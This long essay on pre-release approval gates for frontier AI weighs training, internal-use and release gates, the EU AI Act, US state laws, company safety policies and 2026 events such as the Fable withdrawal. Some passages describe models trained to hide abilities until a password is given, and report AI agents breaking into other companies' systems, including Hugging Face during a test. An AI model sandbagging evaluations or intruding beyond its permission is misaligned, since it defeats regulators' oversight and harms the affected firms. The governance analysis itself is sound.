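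|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Spending on computers and, before long, a file worth stealing | Plans, forecasts, tests of earlier models | Idle computers, a later start | Usually, since few sites can do it | Construction permit |
| Continue past a checkpoint | More spending, a more capable model | Tests of the half-trained model | A pause or, at worst, the training so far | Only with access to company records | Next phase of a drug trial |
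| Use the model internally | Changes it makes to code and systems | In-house tests of the finished model | Slower work for staff | Rarely, without an inspector or whistleblower | Low-power reactor tests |
| Use it to build its successor | Flaws that pass into the next model | Records of internal use | Slower research | Almost never | None |
| Give a few outsiders access | Little, if the company hosts the model | In-house tests and internal use | Delay, and no evidence from users | Often, because users may talk | Early drug trials |
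| Release it generally | Customers' reliance, lessons for rivals | Results from the first users | Income from a finished product | Yes, but not whether it is the approved version | Marketing approval, full-power license |
| Publish the weights | Everything, since nobody can recall the copies | Perhaps months of hosted use | Cheap access and outside research | Yes, but too late | None |

### Decisions inside the company

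Before a training run starts, a reviewer has only the company's plan, its earlier models, and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's average error from the amount of computation and data used to train it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) notes that average performance improves smoothly, but particular abilities, such as arithmetic or unscrambling words, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. The reviewer can expect the new model to be better overall but may not know which particular abilities it will have.

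Security is easier to judge in advance. Before the weights exist, an inspector can check who will have access to them and how well the data center could resist theft. In this respect the gate resembles the site review for a reactor construction permit.

Training is also hard to hide. *Certified Safe* classifies the obstacles to its scheme as shallow, deep or "blurry", and counts secret training runs as shallow. Only a few data centers can train a frontier model, training one is enormously expensive, and a law could make cloud companies check who is renting large numbers of computers.

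A gate at a checkpoint is easy to use because the company can pause training, test the saved copy and resume from the same point. A half-trained model may fail a test that the finished one would pass, so *Certified Safe* recommends that companies give the checkpoint some of the later training before they test it.

A regulator is most likely to miss a skipped gate when a company uses a model internally, since the company could give its engineers a copy as soon as training ended. *Certified Safe* calls this a deep problem. Its remedies include legal protection for whistleblowers, and it cites the Volkswagen employee who defied supervisors in 2015 and told regulators about the software that cheated emissions tests in 11 million vehicles.

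Low-power testing is the reactor stage most like a trial run of a model. A trial run can require cleanup afterward, as testing at Shoreham did, especially if the model has permission to change the company's software. A board could limit the cleanup needed by giving the model read-only access to files at first.

Using an AI model to build its successor has no counterpart among reactors or drugs. The breeder reactor on Lake Erie was meant to make fuel for other reactors, but it didn't design them. An AI model can write the training program, choose the data and grade the tests for the next model, so a fault in the current model could affect both its successor and the checks on that successor.

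This gate is also hard to define. An engineer who asks a model to fix one bug in the training program is using it to build its successor in a small way. A rule that covered every such request would stop ordinary work. A more practical rule could require a decision before the model changes training code, selects training data or judges safety tests without a person checking the result. None of the three proposals discussed below has a separate gate for this.

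### Decisions that reach outsiders

In-house testers cannot try everything that thousands of users will try. Anderljung and colleagues cite the discovery that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that one odd string of letters made it malfunction. Giving a few hundred outsiders access first can reveal some of these surprises while the company can still withdraw the model. Refusing limited access has an unusual drawback, because it leaves the reviewer at the next gate with less evidence.

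A company can reverse the general release of a hosted model more easily than it looks, although withdrawing the model will hurt customers who have built products on it. But the company can't take back what its rivals have learned. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues found that others commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one or two years.

A company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites. Anyone with a copy can also try to train away the model's safety restrictions. A company that has permission to sell access to a model should therefore need separate approval to publish its weights. Refusing approval has a drawback, because published models are cheap to use and let academics study systems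 they could not afford to build.

The start of training and the release are the decisions most visible to outsiders, while the ones in between mostly take place on the company's own computers. A regulator without inspectors inside the company is therefore best placed to control the first and last decisions. A board committee is better placed to control checkpoints, internal use and work on a successor, if it can read the access records itself.

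### The fullest published scheme

*Certified Safe* puts gates along most of this path, run by a hypothetical agency called the Federal AI Administration. A company would first report how much computation it planned to use for training. If the total exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the company would need the agency's permission to continue. The agency could also review a smaller project if its design was unusual.

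To get a training authorization, the company would have to describe the model and its data, give a timetable, explain its safety measures and show that its data centers were secure. It would also have to forecast how well the model will perform at each checkpoint, with a margin of error. A company that predicted too much ability would have to pay for stronger protection than it needed, and if it predicted too little, the agency could pause the run.

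The agency could order a halt if the model already matched the best in the world after a third of its training and was still improving fast, and the company had not forecast this. The agency would need to know only that the company had misjudged its own model, not which new ability was dangerous. This seems a sensible way to use a checkpoint, though it depends on honest forecasts and on tests that measure the right things.

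While training continues, the company and the agency agree on what the finished model must do to qualify for deployment and which experiments would prove it. Aircraft approval normally has a separate stage for this planning. Training a frontier model takes months, so *Certified Safe* schedules the planning during training to avoid some delay. Agreeing on the requirements before the final results arrive should also make them harder to lower afterwards, much as the agreed list of tests does for a reactor with a combined license.

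After training, the company runs the experiments and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The agency has full access to the weights and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without saying beforehand which ones. If the model fails, the company can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower permission. A model unsuitable for the public might still be acceptable for a small group of trusted employees.

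If the agency is satisfied, it issues a model deployment card that lists the permitted uses and their conditions. Every other use is illegal, including internal use. The company must then keep testing the model with the latest techniques for bringing out its abilities, report harmful incidents and admit inspectors. The agency can fine the company or suspend or revoke its permission.

The list of requirements is the weakest part. Aircraft rules draw on decades of experience with accidents and failures. One requires that flight attendants be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. Even so, regulators added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380, because the general rules did not cover everything new about it. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, and *Certified Safe* rates both writing the list and proving that a model meets it as deep problems.

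Companies could also cheat on the tests. Researchers have trained models to imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password, so a dishonest company could hide a model's full abilities from the agency while its staff used them. The company could also get one model approved and then run a different one. *Certified Safe* suggests checking the training data and the computers to establish that the model is the same throughout, but treats this as an unsolved problem.

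### Licensing development, release or both

A year earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had compared two kinds of license. A deployment license would work much like approval to sell a drug, with the developer showing that it had met safety standards before wide release. A development license would apply earlier. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have needed these licenses, though according to the paper, being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

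A deployment license alone might not be enough if models could do large-scale harm. Someone could steal a model before its release. Companies also let staff and hired testers use models before release, so there is no clear line between development and deployment. And a company might never release a model, but use it to invent something and sell that instead.

Their development license requires much less than the authorization in *Certified Safe*. A company might have to protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. A regulator can check most of this without predicting what the model will be able to do. American law already requires similar permission for some risky development work. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register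 and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues also propose how a company should respond to the test results. A model with no apparent severe risk could go ahead. If the results were unclear, the company would keep the weights away from risky recipients and monitor the model closely, perhaps for 12 months. A model with both safe and dangerous uses could be released with tested restrictions. If the company could not control a severe risk, it should keep the model secure, not deploy it, and consider deleting it.

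This is more useful than a plain yes or no, because a reviewer who can only approve or refuse will be tempted to approve doubtful cases. But someone must decide when the doubt is serious enough to stop the model, and the paper leaves that threshold to later standards.

They thought licensing would be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023, and they wanted standards, test methods and expert regulators to exist first. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 94 percent at least somewhat agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before training. The result doesn't show support for letting a government refuse permission based on those assessments.

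The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, puts its main gate later, just before a model becomes widely available. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and on the FDA's rules for high-risk medical software rather than mainly on drug approval. Its argument depends on distinguishing where a risk begins from where it spreads. For example, a model may learn to write fraudulent emails during training, but most criminals can use that ability only after release.

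The proposal asks companies only to notify the regulator before large training runs and share information about them. It compares small-scale release, such as to vetted researchers, to clinical trials. The developer would then have to prove to the regulator that the model was safe enough for public release. Until good standards existed, the regulator could rely on transparency and exploratory tests, and tighten the requirements as it learned. In high-risk fields such as medicine, a specialist agency would also have to approve each use.

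The AI Now Institute (2024) favors focusing on these specific uses. A reviewer can test whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumors, but can't list every harm that a general model might cause. The institute thinks that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for the underlying models.

Although that argument about evidence is good, it is a poor reason to leave the earlier decisions ungated. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns against relying on the companies that build on a model to manage its risks, because those risks may have spread before anyone reviews the application, but the institute's own main gate also comes after internal use.

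### What has become outdated

These proposals date from 2023 and 2024, and the compute threshold is now their most outdated part. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations might identify models beyond any that existed then. *Certified Safe* took the same figure from President Biden's executive order and reported no known model above it as of August 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had used several times that many operations.

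A fixed compute threshold also exempts increasingly capable models over time. *Certified Safe* predicted this and called it a deep problem. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that trend, performance that took 10²⁶ operations in August 2024 would take only about 9 × 10²⁴ by December 2026, because 28 months is 3.5 halvings, a factor of about 11.

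There were early signs that this was already happening. Mistral 7B, a small model from late 2023, beat Gopher, a 2021 model with 40 times as many weights, on a common test of knowledge. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which competed with that year's leading American models on many tests. The published sizes of the model and its training data imply that training it took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

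Training computation has also become a poorer measure of ability. In September 2024, a month after *Certified Safe* appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it spent more computation on each question. A threshold based only on training computation leaves out this later computation. A developer can also train a small model on a stronger one's answers. Stanford researchers did so in 2023 for less than $600, though the result was only a partial imitation of ChatGPT.

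This gives a regulator reason both to raise the threshold, to avoid reviewing every university laboratory, and to lower it, to catch every dangerous model. *Certified Safe* suggests several tiers of increasing scrutiny. A compute threshold is probably better used now to determine who must notify the regulator. Test results, the access a model will have and the developer's record could then determine who needs approval. A board has an easier job because it can apply its rules to the company's next main model and to any other model that beats the current one in tests.

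Two other assumptions are out of date. *Certified Safe* assumed that a developer would release a new generation every one or two years, but leading developers now release major versions every few months, so a model could be replaced before a long review of it is finished. Developers also now use their own models for much of their programming and research, so a scheme that reviews models only at release misses more of the risk than it did in 2023.

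### What an early gate is worth

Invented figures can help in deciding whether a gate before training is worth having when there is already one before release. Suppose 5 percent of projects are dangerous and each of these would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is then 50 units per project.

Reviewers at the early gate have little evidence and detect 30 percent of the dangerous projects, but they stop those projects before they do any harm. This prevents 0.30 × 50 = 15 units of harm per project. Reviewers at the late gate detect 80 percent, but 40 percent of the harm can happen before then, through theft or internal use. The late gate therefore prevents 0.80 × 0.60 × 50 = 24 units per project.

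With both gates, only the 70 percent of dangerous projects that pass the early gate reach the late one. If the two gates make independent errors, the late gate prevents 0.70 × 24 = 16.8 units, and the total is 31.8. That is 7.8 units more than the late gate would prevent alone, only about half of the 15 that the early gate would prevent alone.

The early gate also causes losses. Suppose that a safe project is worth 200 units more than it still has to spend, and that the early gate wrongly refuses 2 percent of safe projects. This loses 0.95 × 0.02 × 200 = 3.8 units per project. If the review also delays every project by a month, at a loss of 2 units a month, the total loss is 5.8 units per project, and the early gate still has a net benefit of 2.0 units. One more month of delay would eliminate that benefit, as would wrongly refusing about 3 percent of safe projects.

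The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Extra harm prevented by the early gate | Its cost | Net value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original figures | 7.8 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| It catches only projects the late gate would also catch | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| The review takes three months | 7.8 | 9.8 | −2.0 |
| Only 2 percent of projects are dangerous | 3.1 | 5.9 | −2.8 |
| Only 10 percent of the harm can happen before the late gate | 4.2 | 5.8 | −1.6 |

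The second row is probably more realistic than assuming independent errors, because both reviewers may rely on the same company's tests and share the same mistaken ideas about what is dangerous. The calculation leaves out the training money saved when the early gate stops a dangerous project, but so few projects are dangerous that this would add little.

Based on the last row, it may be better to move the late gate to just before internal use. If only 10 percent of the harm can happen before that point, and the tests still detect 80 percent of dangerous projects, this single gate prevents 0.80 × 0.90 × 50 = 36 units, more than the other two gates together, with only one review. The tests would probably be somewhat worse, because no outsiders would have tried the model yet, but the single gate would still match the pair if its detection rate fell to 71 percent.

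Internal use therefore looks like the best point for a company's board to make its main safety decision. A regulator could choose the same point only if it could see what happens inside the company. Otherwise, it may have to accept the weaker pair of gates because it can enforce them.

Whether to gate training can depend on the size of the possible harm. If a dangerous project would do 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, a gate before training would prevent 78 units beyond what the gate at release prevents, and it could wrongly refuse 40 percent of safe projects and still break even. It would be worth adding even alongside a gate before internal use, since it would still prevent another 42 units. Much of the disagreement over training licenses is probably about the size of the possible harm, which nobody can measure well.

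## AI gates already in force or proposed in law

No American or European law requires a developer to get outside approval before training or releasing a frontier model. China's 2023 rules, however, require a company to pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public. The published test standard includes banks of questions on politically forbidden subjects. A binding gate on release is therefore workable, at least for a government that mainly wants to control what chatbots tell people.

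### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask the government whether an unreleased model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed the signing because of concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order shortened the window.

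The 30 days come before limited access, not general release. If a company then limits access to its trusted partners for two months, officials could first see the model about 90 days before the public does.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Officials may share their results with developers, but a company can't check its own model in advance because the threshold is secret.

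The order gives no one the power to refuse permission and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. One section cannot be used to create a mandatory license, but that limit does not apply to the rest of the order or to the government's powers under other laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but considers the new benchmarks and review window significant. Congress could later make both compulsory without designing them from scratch.

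The agencies had finished the framework by early August, according to a comparison on Goryachev's blog, which lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants. Testing is still voluntary and lasts up to 30 days. The government had restricted two models before the framework was finished.

### Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable, a general-use version of its Mythos model, on June 9. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and nobody had objected. On Thursday evening and Friday morning, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials about the model. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it, and by that night it was offline.

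The Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Fable and Mythos, which essentially forced Anthropic to take both off the market, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The legal basis was presumably the department's export controls, which can treat giving a foreigner access to sensitive technology as an export even inside the United States. A company that sells access over the internet can't easily sort its customers by nationality, so a ban on foreigners can force it to cut off everyone.

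Two weeks later, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Access began with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving customers one at a time.

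OpenAI's own tests had not put the model in the company's most dangerous category for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that the strongest version, Sol, found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to find weaknesses. The company said it was limiting the release at the government's request because the framework in the June order did not exist yet.

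The restrictions ended in early July. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the general launch would be on July 9, after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. A White House official told Axios that the administration had not given OpenAI a "green light", because the company didn't need one.

The official seems to have been legally right. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's product off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. If the administration never formally refused permission, OpenAI had no refusal to challenge in court.

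Fable, by contrast, faced no gate before its release, but a binding order then stopped it. Anthropic could not rely on the government's earlier silence. The FDA can also stop a drug trial after staying silent, but only on grounds listed in its regulations, which it must explain in writing.

The officials may still have been right about the danger. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Speed was also an advantage, since the government acted within about a day of the first calls. But outsiders can't tell whether Fable was more dangerous than GPT-5.6, whether the government applied the same test to both, or what Anthropic could have done beforehand to pass. Amazon's role makes this harder to judge. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it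 also develops competing ones. Its spokesperson said governments often seek its advice on security risks.

The government could have announced which abilities it was testing for, who would decide, and by when. It could have kept the test questions secret, so publishing these criteria would not have revealed how to attack a browser.

### The September accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to prevent their models from breaking into other computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both already reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies.

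The accord also calls for an independent committee at board level. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says the committee's job is to review internal reports on the company's controls, which does not by itself give it a veto. The accord isn't tied to any particular decision and sets no deadline. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

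Still, the accord helps a director who wants a real veto. Every company that signed needs such a committee anyway, so the director only has to argue about what powers it should have.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He did not say whether the board could refuse anything.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15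 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

California's SB 53 doesn't let any official block a model's release, but the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the developer's own published framework. If that framework says the company won't release a model until a committee agrees, the state can fine the company for releasing it without the committee's agreement. The company can avoid a fine by changing the commitment, but it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

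SB 53 also covers some activity before release. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively internally. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This is only reporting, but it makes it harder for developers to keep the pre-release stage entirely secret.

The $1 million fine is small for the largest companies. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The fine might still matter because a public finding that a company broke its safety promises could help people who sue it later.

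The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI describes Illinois's SB 315 as having the same core requirements as these two laws.

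### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act comes closer to a veto. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

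The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model. But if the Commission later finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

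The Commission's power resembles the FDA's power to withdraw a drug more than its power to refuse approval. It has the same weakness, since the Commission has to build a case while people keep using the model.

Developers can make a stricter commitment by signing the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice. They agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The commitment covers more stages of a project than almost any other rule, but the developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

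### The companies' own policies

OpenAI has the clearest internal veto. Its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. A group of employees advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide. In October 2025, however, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. The attorneys general obtained this agreement when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring.

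Two outside officials have a stake in the committee's power, which makes it harder to remove than an ordinary board rule. OpenAI still doesn't need the committee's approval for each model, so releases go ahead by default. To step in, the directors must know enough about a model early enough.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a security test. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack, and that emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. A veto over releases would not have covered the attack, because OpenAI was still testing.

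Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a written argument that a model is safe once it reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. An internal governance body must accept the argument before general release. For some risks, including the risk that a model could greatly speed up AI research, the same requirement applies before large-scale internal use. This is a better default than OpenAI's because deployment can't proceed until the body decides, but the people making the decision work for Google.

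Anthropic used to promise to hold back a model if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, partly because a pause by one company would not stop its rivals. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and outside review.

Anthropic has since given some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These evaluators could notice internal use that a regulator would miss, but they have no veto over it.

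### Proposals for a federal law

Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government access to a model 45 days before release, 15 days more than the June order. The extra time would help reviewers who need to build new tests, but access is a veto only if someone can act on a bad result.

In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation that would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, for whatever reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

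In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this is not really a gate. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for ordinary failures, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan also objects that the rule would be weakest when the center was busiest. A missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

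The center would need few people by the standards of a drug regulator. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and one team needs eight weeks to evaluate each model, for a total of 160 team-weeks a year. Three teams could supply at most 156, so the center would need a fourth, which would also give it some slack. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for the center, or $5 million per evaluation if it spent all the money on these 20 evaluations. Khan thinks the harder problems are hiring experts whom AI companies can pay much more and setting up secure computers for classified tests.

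The usual excuse for automatic permission is weak here because there are so few models to review. Unlike the FDA's drug reviewers, an AI evaluator could know the date of every major release months ahead.

The blueprint would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns Congress not to replace them before the federal system works, because tests for some of the most serious risks don't exist yet. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

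Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published about a week after OpenAI's proposal, would let the government "block or deter" the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Companies would have to hire independent evaluators, and penalties would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

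The phrase "block or deter" in Anthropic's proposal could describe a law that lets the government veto a release or one that only lets it fine the company afterward. Anthropic also allows for a lighter approach at first, so Congress could adopt much of the proposal without creating a veto.

Anthropic published its request for a power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against abuse, about two days before the government forced Fable off the market without any such safeguards.

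In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The academic licensing schemes have no separate gate for that decision.

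A fixed wait is easier to administer than an approval because nobody has to judge the model, and a slow reviewer can't extend it. But the wait ends even if nobody has found out whether the model is safe. It only helps if evaluators test the model during that time and somebody can act on what they find, for example by blocking training.

The wait could slow development considerably. A company that now builds a new generation every 120 days would take 180 to 210 days if it could do nothing useful while it waited. The actual delay would be smaller because engineers could keep working with the older model. "Much stronger" also needs a definition, or companies will argue that each new model is only slightly better than the last.

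Amodei doesn't want such a law to set a maximum standard. States could impose stricter rules in most areas, and complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

The table compares the main American and European rules. A law based on either of the last two proposals would still have to settle much of the detail.

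| Rule | Decision | Who can refuse | Clock | If the reviewer is silent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force or agreed** | | | | | |
| June 2026 order | Release to trusted partners | Nobody | Up to 30 days | Company proceeds | None |
| White House accord | None in particular | Nobody | None | Company proceeds | None |
| California's SB 53 (New York and Illinois are similar) | Release; reports on internal use | Nobody | Report due by release | Company proceeds | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
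| EU AI Act | Supply in the EU | European Commission, after release | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold | Company proceeds | Up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million |
| EU code of practice | Development, release and use | The developer | Report due around release | Company proceeds | None of its own |
| OpenAI's policy | Release | Leaders; nonprofit's safety committee | None | Company proceeds | None fixed |
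| Google DeepMind's policy | Release and some internal use | Internal governance body | None | Model waits | None |
| Anthropic's policy | Mainly release | Company leaders | None | No outside reviewer | None |
| **Proposed** | | | | | |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Public release | Nobody | Deadline set by law | Company proceeds | None for ignoring advice |
| Anthropic's framework | Deployment | Government, if Congress chooses blocking | For Congress to set | For Congress to set | Share of worldwide revenue |
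| Amodei's outline | Training; building a successor | Government, for risky training | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before building a successor | Work resumes after the wait | For Congress to set |

Only two of the rules in force let a body with some independence from management issue a binding refusal. The European Commission can act after a release and OpenAI's safety committee can act before one, but in both cases the company may go ahead if that body does nothing.

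None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

### Objections to giving the government a veto

Some critics of AI licensing worry that officials would use a safety veto for political purposes. They could hold up a model because they dislike the company's politics or want to help a competitor. These critics include Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group.

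The events of June 2026 give this worry some support. The government acted against Fable after calls from other companies, and AI executives are major political donors. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the money affected how the government treated either model, but without published criteria or written reasons, the government has no good way to show that it didn't.

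The usual reply is that the government has this power even without a licensing law, since it forced Fable off the market without one. A statute could require public criteria, a named decision-maker, written reasons and a quick appeal. Khan adds that an agency changing binding rules would normally have to consult the public and justify the change. I think this is right about individual decisions, but a law gives less protection against pressure on the whole agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has operated under detailed statutes for decades, and a president could still tell it to work faster and change its priorities.

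Licensing could also protect large firms from new competitors. A $10 million review is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $100 million. Khan compares the required audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches as it is about to catch up with the leaders.

Congress could pay for the reviews or exempt smaller companies, as Anthropic proposes. But a small company can also build a dangerous model. DeepSeek's V3 probably used less than a third of the 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's threshold. Public funding would be a better way to cover the cost of reviews, though delays would still hurt a startup more than a large firm. Informal control can favor large firms too. When officials approve a model's first customers one by one, a small business without contacts in Washington is unlikely to be among them.

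Critics also object on First Amendment grounds. They argue that software and the text a model produces are forms of speech, so requiring a license to release a model would be requiring a license to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Unlike source code, model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of anything, and the Supreme Court has not decided how much protection they deserve.

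The government can answer that it regulates what a model does, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, rather than what it expresses. That argument is strongest for internal use and hosted services, and weakest for publishing weights, the step that nobody can reverse.

If courts did treat a release as protected speech, the default rule would have to change. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system under which a state board had to approve films before anyone could show them. The Court required a censor, within a short, fixed time, to either grant the license or go to court and prove its case. A law that kept a model off the market with no deadline for the regulator's decision would probably fail that test. Adding a firm deadline and a quick hearing would give it a better chance.

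The last common objection is that a veto would let China catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China down in other ways, such as controls on chip exports. The strength of this answer depends on the size of the lead. If the lead were six months, one 90-day wait would use up half of it, and a second would use up the rest unless China also slowed down. A single 30-day review is much easier to defend against this objection than a wait that applies to every generation of models.

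## Where the comparison with reactors and drugs fails

A government could have full legal power to veto an AI model and still be unable to use that power well. The FDA's veto depends on facts about drugs as well as on the law. A drug is one substance, a known company makes it, and doctors have spent more than a century learning how drugs harm people.

Hatz lists the common objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, it develops quickly, and people disagree about its risks. These objections are fair, but they don't show which part of a licensing system would fail. Carpenter and Ezell provide a better guide by listing six conditions that they think have made approval regulation workable for drugs.

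### Six conditions for a working veto

A regulator has to know what product it is approving. A drug is identified by its molecule, and thousands of patients take the same substance, so researchers can combine their results. An AI model's name identifies the product much less precisely, because more training or different surrounding software can change what the model does. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access and without the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A regulator can't learn from those results how the model would behave with the safeguards on.

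The regulator also has to know which firms to watch, and the main AI developers are fairly easy to identify. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its pilot study of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. The many companies that build products on those firms' models are harder to track. They can change the safeguards, but they usually know less about the model than its developer does.

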